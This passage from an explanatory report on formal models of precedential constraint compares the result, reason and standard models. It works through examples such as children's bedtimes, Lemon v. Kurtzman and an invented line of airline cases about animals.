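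Mullins proposes using both versions, for different kinds of precedent. A strict precedent excludes the opposing reasons. A persuasive precedent is one that a court should take seriously but may depart from even without a distinguishing factor, and it supplies a ranking that a good enough reason can override. The later court could find for the plaintiff if *Young* were only persuasive. If *Young* were strict, the court would have to find for the defendant, even if a persuasive precedent favored the plaintiff and the court thought that precedent was the better decision.

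This division doesn't show that strict precedents must work by exclusion. Mullins acknowledges that rankings alone could account for the same division. Rankings from past cases would always take priority over the court's own if the precedents were strict, but not if they were persuasive. The case for exclusion therefore depends mainly on how well it describes what judges think they are doing.

### Cases with several grounds, or a test that goes beyond the facts

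Rigoni accepts the basic model but argues that some decisions do not fit its assumption that each case has a single rule based on a reason present in the facts.

One kind of case has several grounds, each sufficient by itself. In a dispute involving the Newport Yacht Basin Association, a trial court awarded the defendant its legal fees based on a clause giving fees to the winning party, an indemnity clause, and general principles of fairness about indemnity. If the case can have only one rule, that rule must combine all three grounds, so it applies only where all three are present. The appeal court could also have disposed of the combined rule by rejecting just one ground, but it rejected each separately.

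Rigoni's repair lets a case have several rules. This hardly changes the logic, because such a case works like several cases with the same facts and different rules. Suppose Jo had said that Emma's age and her chores were each enough. Two rules would give {*D*} < {*A*} and {*D*} < {*C*}, whereas a combined rule would give only {*D*} < {*A*, *C*}.

The harder kind is a decision that sets out a framework for future cases. In *Lemon v. Kurtzman* (1971), the United States Supreme Court considered state laws that gave public money to religious schools. It said that such a law must have a secular purpose, that its main effect must neither advance nor inhibit religion, and that it must not entangle government excessively with religion. The laws met the purpose requirement but failed the entanglement requirement, and the Court did not decide whether they met the effect requirement. Horty's definition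 can produce a rule only about entanglement, because the challengers won on that ground, but lawyers treated the whole test as law.

To capture it, Rigoni allows rules based on reasons that were not present in the case. The lack of a secular purpose or a mainly religious effect would then count against a law as heavily as entanglement did in *Lemon*. He also adds rules that lead from plain facts to an intermediate finding, such as whether a law has a secular purpose, and ranks the reasons for and against each finding separately. The Court's view that the laws in *Lemon* had a secular purpose could then bind later courts considering similar laws, even though the states lost.

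Unlike allowing several rules, allowing absent reasons would have the drawback of giving binding force to some remarks that would normally be *obiter dicta*. Rigoni recognises that this repair moves away from the common law's focus on the facts at hand, and leaves the question of whether *Lemon* should be read this way to constitutional scholars.

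## What a court's stated reasons add

The reason Jo gave for letting Emma stay up has no effect in the result model but is the basis for a ranking in the reason model. A third child, invented for this report, shows the difference. Sam, a visiting cousin, is nine and has done his homework, but he has not finished his dinner or done his chores. If "chores not done" does not count as a separate factor, Sam's facts are {*A*, *D*}, compared with {*A*, *C*, *D*} for Emma.

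On the result model, Jack may send Sam to bed because Emma had done her chores and Sam has not, so his position is not at least as strong as hers. On the reason model, Jack must let Sam stay up. The unfinished dinner is the only factor against Sam, so a refusal would have to rest on {*D*}. That would rank {*A*} < {*D*}, but Jo has already ranked them the other way.

Prakken (2021), in *A formal analysis of some factor- and precedent-based accounts of precedential constraint*, proves a quick test for such comparisons. In a consistent case base, the reason model requires a decision for one side exactly when that side won some earlier case that meets two conditions:

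- The new case contains every factor in the reason the earlier court cited.
- The new case contains no factor for the other side that the earlier case lacked.

The result model shares the second condition, but its first condition requires every factor that favored the winner, whether or not the court cited it. On the reason model, each factor for the winner that a court leaves out of its reason doubles the number of fact situations its decision settles. Jo left out the chores and Jack left out Max's unfinished dinner. Of the household's 16 possible situations, their two decisions settle six on the result model and twelve on the reason model. The four that remain open on both models are those in which a child under nine has done their homework.

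### When the two models agree

Horty proved two results in 2011 about how the models relate. The first is that the reason model requires every decision that the result model requires. Suppose a new case is at least as strong for the winner as some precedent. It then contains the reason the earlier court cited, and every factor for the other side was already present in the precedent and was outweighed there. A decision for the other side would have to rest on some of those outweighed factors and rank them above the earlier court's reason, which contradicts the ranking from the precedent.

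The second result is that the models coincide if courts always cite every factor that favours the winner. If Jo had cited Emma's chores as well as her age, Jack could have refused Sam on either model. The *Introduction* to Horty's 2025 book therefore treats the result model, on a charitable reading, as a special case of the reason model.

That reading resembles the jurist Arthur Goodhart's view from 1930. Goodhart held that the ratio of a case connects its material facts to its outcome, and he gave little weight to how the court worded its reasons. As Mullins explains, the wording may still be essential for identifying which facts the court treated as material, but it adds no constraint of its own.

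On this view, much depends on which facts were material. If Jo had treated the chores as immaterial, Emma's facts would be {*A*, *D*}, the same as Sam's, and even the result model would require a yes. The models differ only over facts that a court accepts as relevant but does not rely on.

### Why a rule that courts can rewrite still binds

The standard model gives weight to the court's wording, which raises Simpson's puzzle of how a rule can bind courts that may rewrite it. Horty bases his answer on his proof in *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* that the standard model allows the same decisions as the reason model when courts must meet the Raz/Simpson conditions to narrow a rule.

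To see why, suppose Jo's rule covers a new case, but Jack wants to refuse for some reason *R*. On the standard model, he adds "unless *R*" to Jo's rule. The amended rule must still let Emma stay up, and it fails only if her case contained every factor in *R*. On the reason model, Jack's refusal conflicts with Jo's decision only if *R* was among the reasons that lost in Emma's case, which again requires that her case contained every factor in *R*.

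The ranking behind a rule, rather than its wording, binds the later court, so the wording can change many times while the ranking stays in place.

But the equivalence depends on what counts as narrowing. Taken literally, the Raz/Simpson conditions would let Jack limit Jo's rule to children of nine or over who have done their chores, since that rule is narrower than the original and still lets Emma stay up. Jack could then refuse Sam, which the reason model forbids. The equivalence therefore holds only if courts narrow a rule by adding exceptions for reasons on the other side, as Jack did with the homework, and never by adding more factors that favor the winning side.

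The two models allow the same decisions, so no record of what courts have decided could favour one over the other. Horty prefers the reason model because he thinks it better explains how courts reason under precedent and how decisions bind. He also argues that it separates distinguishing from overruling. If distinguishing means amending a rule, it looks like a minor form of overruling. On the reason model, a court that distinguishes a precedent only adds to the ranking of reasons, whereas a court that overrules one removes rankings.

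### When an absence counts as a reason

Sam won on the reason model because "chores not done" did not count against him. If it did count against him, as a factor *N*, Jack could refuse because of the chores, and that decision would rank {*A*} < {*N*}. Emma's case would not contradict this ranking, because she had done her chores. Sam's case would then be open on both models.

The result model still requires the same decisions, because the missing chores already counted as a difference between Sam and Emma. Prakken proves that adding negative factors of this kind never changes what the result model requires. Adding them can, however, reduce what the reason model requires.

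In *Weakening the Plaintiff's Case Without Strengthening the Defendant's*, Broughton (2025) shows that the two models can become equivalent. Normally, only the result model lets a court depart from a precedent merely because the new case lacks one of the winner's factors. But if every missing factor for one side counts as a factor for the other, a court can always cite the absence as a new reason, so the reason model also lets it depart from the precedent. In the household example, counting undone chores against a child reduces the number of settled situations from twelve to ten. If the absence of each of the four factors counts for the other side, the number falls to six, the same as under the result model.

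Broughton's explanation starts with factors that come in degrees, the kind for which Horty found the collapse in 2019. Prakken illustrates the problem with a dispute about whether someone who went abroad has changed their home for tax purposes. In the precedent, the taxpayer spent 30 months abroad and earned 60% of their income there. The court found a change and ruled that 12 months abroad was enough. The next taxpayer spent 24 months abroad and earned 75% of their income there. On Horty's 2019 model, the second court is free to decide against a change, even though 24 months is twice what the first court required, because 24 months supports a change less strongly than 30. On a scale, anything that weakens one side strengthens the other, so the shorter stay gives the court a new reason, absent from the precedent, against finding a change.

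Horty later revised the model so that some decisions conflict with a precedent even when they rest on a new reason. Broughton points out that this again makes it possible to weaken one side without giving the other a reason that a court may rely on. Prakken's alternative requires the earlier court's rule to set a threshold on every scale. If that rule was at least 12 months and at least 60%, the second taxpayer wins. Prakken concedes that this version can express less than Horty's, but argues that it is easier to apply because nobody has to decide at what length a stay stops favouring one side and starts favouring the other.

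With simple factors, the two models collapse into one only to the extent that the absence of a factor counts as a reason. Courts often treat it as one. Broughton cites one New York tax case in which the taxpayer had kept his condo and another in which the taxpayers had sold their house. In a 2021 trade secrets case, a federal appeals court noted in the plaintiff's favor that neither the plaintiff's patent nor its product displays had disclosed the secret. A disclosure would have helped the defendant.

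The absence of a bribe, by contrast, does not strengthen the defendant's reasons. This can seem paradoxical, because in a lawsuit what hurts one side should help the other. Broughton resolves the paradox by separating the strength of a side's reasons from its chance of winning. Learning that there was no bribe makes the defendant more likely to win, but the court still could not give it as a reason for its decision.

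A further difficulty is that the collapse requires later courts to resolve every silence in a judgment one way or the other. If a court does not mention whether a dog was on a leash, a later court may not be entitled to assume that it was loose. But when a judgment about an innocent misrepresentation does not say whether the plaintiff relied on it, Broughton thinks later courts can probably assume that she did, since a court that found otherwise would almost certainly have said so.

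Horty suggested in 2011 that it may be sensible to decide for each factor whether its absence counts. Prakken describes a stricter test from Rissland and Ashley, who developed HYPO. They would include a negative factor only if judges had said in some case that the absence favoured the other side. That rule is sensible for coding past decisions, but Jack could still be the first to hold undone chores against a child. The household already does this with homework, so his reason would hardly be a new kind. The reason model's contribution is secure only where a factor's absence is neutral, as it is with bribery.

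### Rereading a precedent

Jack can also refuse Sam without citing a new factor, by rereading Emma's case as resting on both her age and her chores, although Jo mentioned only her age. Mullins calls this restrictive reinterpretation and illustrates it with an invented line of cases about whether an airline discriminates against a passenger by keeping an animal off a flight. In these cases, "restrained" means on a leash or in a cage.

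| Case | For the passenger | For the airline | Winner and cited reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crocodile | restrained | safety or hygiene risk | airline: the risk |
| First dog | restrained, assistance animal | safety or hygiene risk | passenger: assistance animal |
| Second dog | assistance animal, separate ticket | safety or hygiene risk | passenger: assistance animal |
| New dog | assistance animal | safety or hygiene risk | undecided |

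The court in the first dog case distinguished the crocodile case. In both dog cases, the court ranked being an assistance animal above the risk, so under the reason model the new passenger must win, even though this dog is loose. A court that dislikes this result can reinterpret the first decision as based on the dog being a restrained assistance animal, and the second as based on the dog being an assistance animal with its own ticket. The new dog has neither a leash nor a ticket, so under this reading neither precedent applies and the airline may win.

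A later court that rereads a precedent may add to its stated reason only factors that were present in the case and favoured the winner, and it must leave the facts and the outcome alone. Mullins proves that rereading within these limits keeps a consistent case base consistent and never frees a court from anything the result model requires. But courts can keep adding factors until they read every precedent as resting on all of the winner's factors, and then, by Horty's second result from 2011, the two models coincide.

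Real courts do reinterpret precedents. Under the former English doctrine of common employment, an employer was not liable when one employee injured another. The House of Lords avoided the doctrine by interpreting the earlier decisions as applying only to employees engaged in the same activity. The American legal realist Karl Llewellyn described the extreme form of reinterpretation, in which a later court confines a case to its particular facts.

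Horty calls the practice "negative distinguishing" and argues that it is implied overruling, because it removes part of the ranking. After the rereading, the first dog case no longer ranks being an assistance animal above the risk, only the combination of assistance animal and restraint. If this is overruling, courts without the power to overrule may not do it, and the reason model still constrains them fully.

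Mullins agrees that rereading is a form of overruling but calls it constrained overruling, because part of the precedent survives. A court that overrules the first dog case outright removes all its rankings, while one that rereads it still has to let a restrained assistance dog on board if the facts are otherwise the same. The difference is real, but it does little to show that a court's stated reasons bind anyone, because only the constraint of the result model is sure to survive rereading, and that constraint does not depend on those reasons.

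Mullins's suggestion that there are good reasons to reserve rereading for courts that can also overrule does more to limit the damage. Such a court could have removed the precedent entirely, so little is lost if it only weakens it. In the United States, lower courts may have even less freedom than the reason model gives them, since Broughton has argued in earlier work that the strict rule model describes how higher courts bind them. English writers are more permissive. Lamond treats rereading as a common way of distinguishing, and thinks that for most purposes it does not matter whether a court that distinguishes a precedent has also reread it. If any court that can distinguish can also reread, Mullins's limit fails and the collapse reaches the lower courts.

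His other defence is that repeated use of a ratio makes it harder to reread. In one version, two cases are related if the same side won both for the same cited reason and they share at least one opposing factor. A court that rereads one must reread the other in the same way. The two dog cases are related, so the court cannot add restraint to only one ratio. It cannot add restraint to both, because the second case has no record that the dog was restrained, and it cannot add a separate ticket to both, because the first dog had none. The original ratio therefore stands, and the new passenger wins.

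As related cases accumulate, they share fewer of the winner's factors, so a court has fewer to add to the ratio. A single precedent lacks this protection. Emma's case is the only one in which either parent has relied on a child's age, so Jack could reinterpret it freely. If Jo had decided Sam's case first and let him stay up because he was nine, nobody could later have added doing chores to her ratio, because Sam had not done his.

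Mullins hesitates to make this a formal requirement because it would let a ratio bind beyond the facts of the cases in which courts had applied it, and he thinks a court has authority only over the facts before it. He prefers to treat it as a matter of coherence. A court may reread one dog case without the other, but it will struggle to justify doing so on principle. On this view the formal collapse remains, but the risk of looking opportunistic deters courts from doing this.

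Stated reasons still constrain later courts on this weaker view. On the result model, a court facing the new dog could ignore both precedents, since the winner in each had a factor that this passenger lacks. On Mullins's account, the cited reason fits the new case, so the court must reinterpret both decisions to avoid following them. Similarly, Jack could refuse Sam, but he would have to claim that Emma stayed up partly because of her chores, though Jo never said so.
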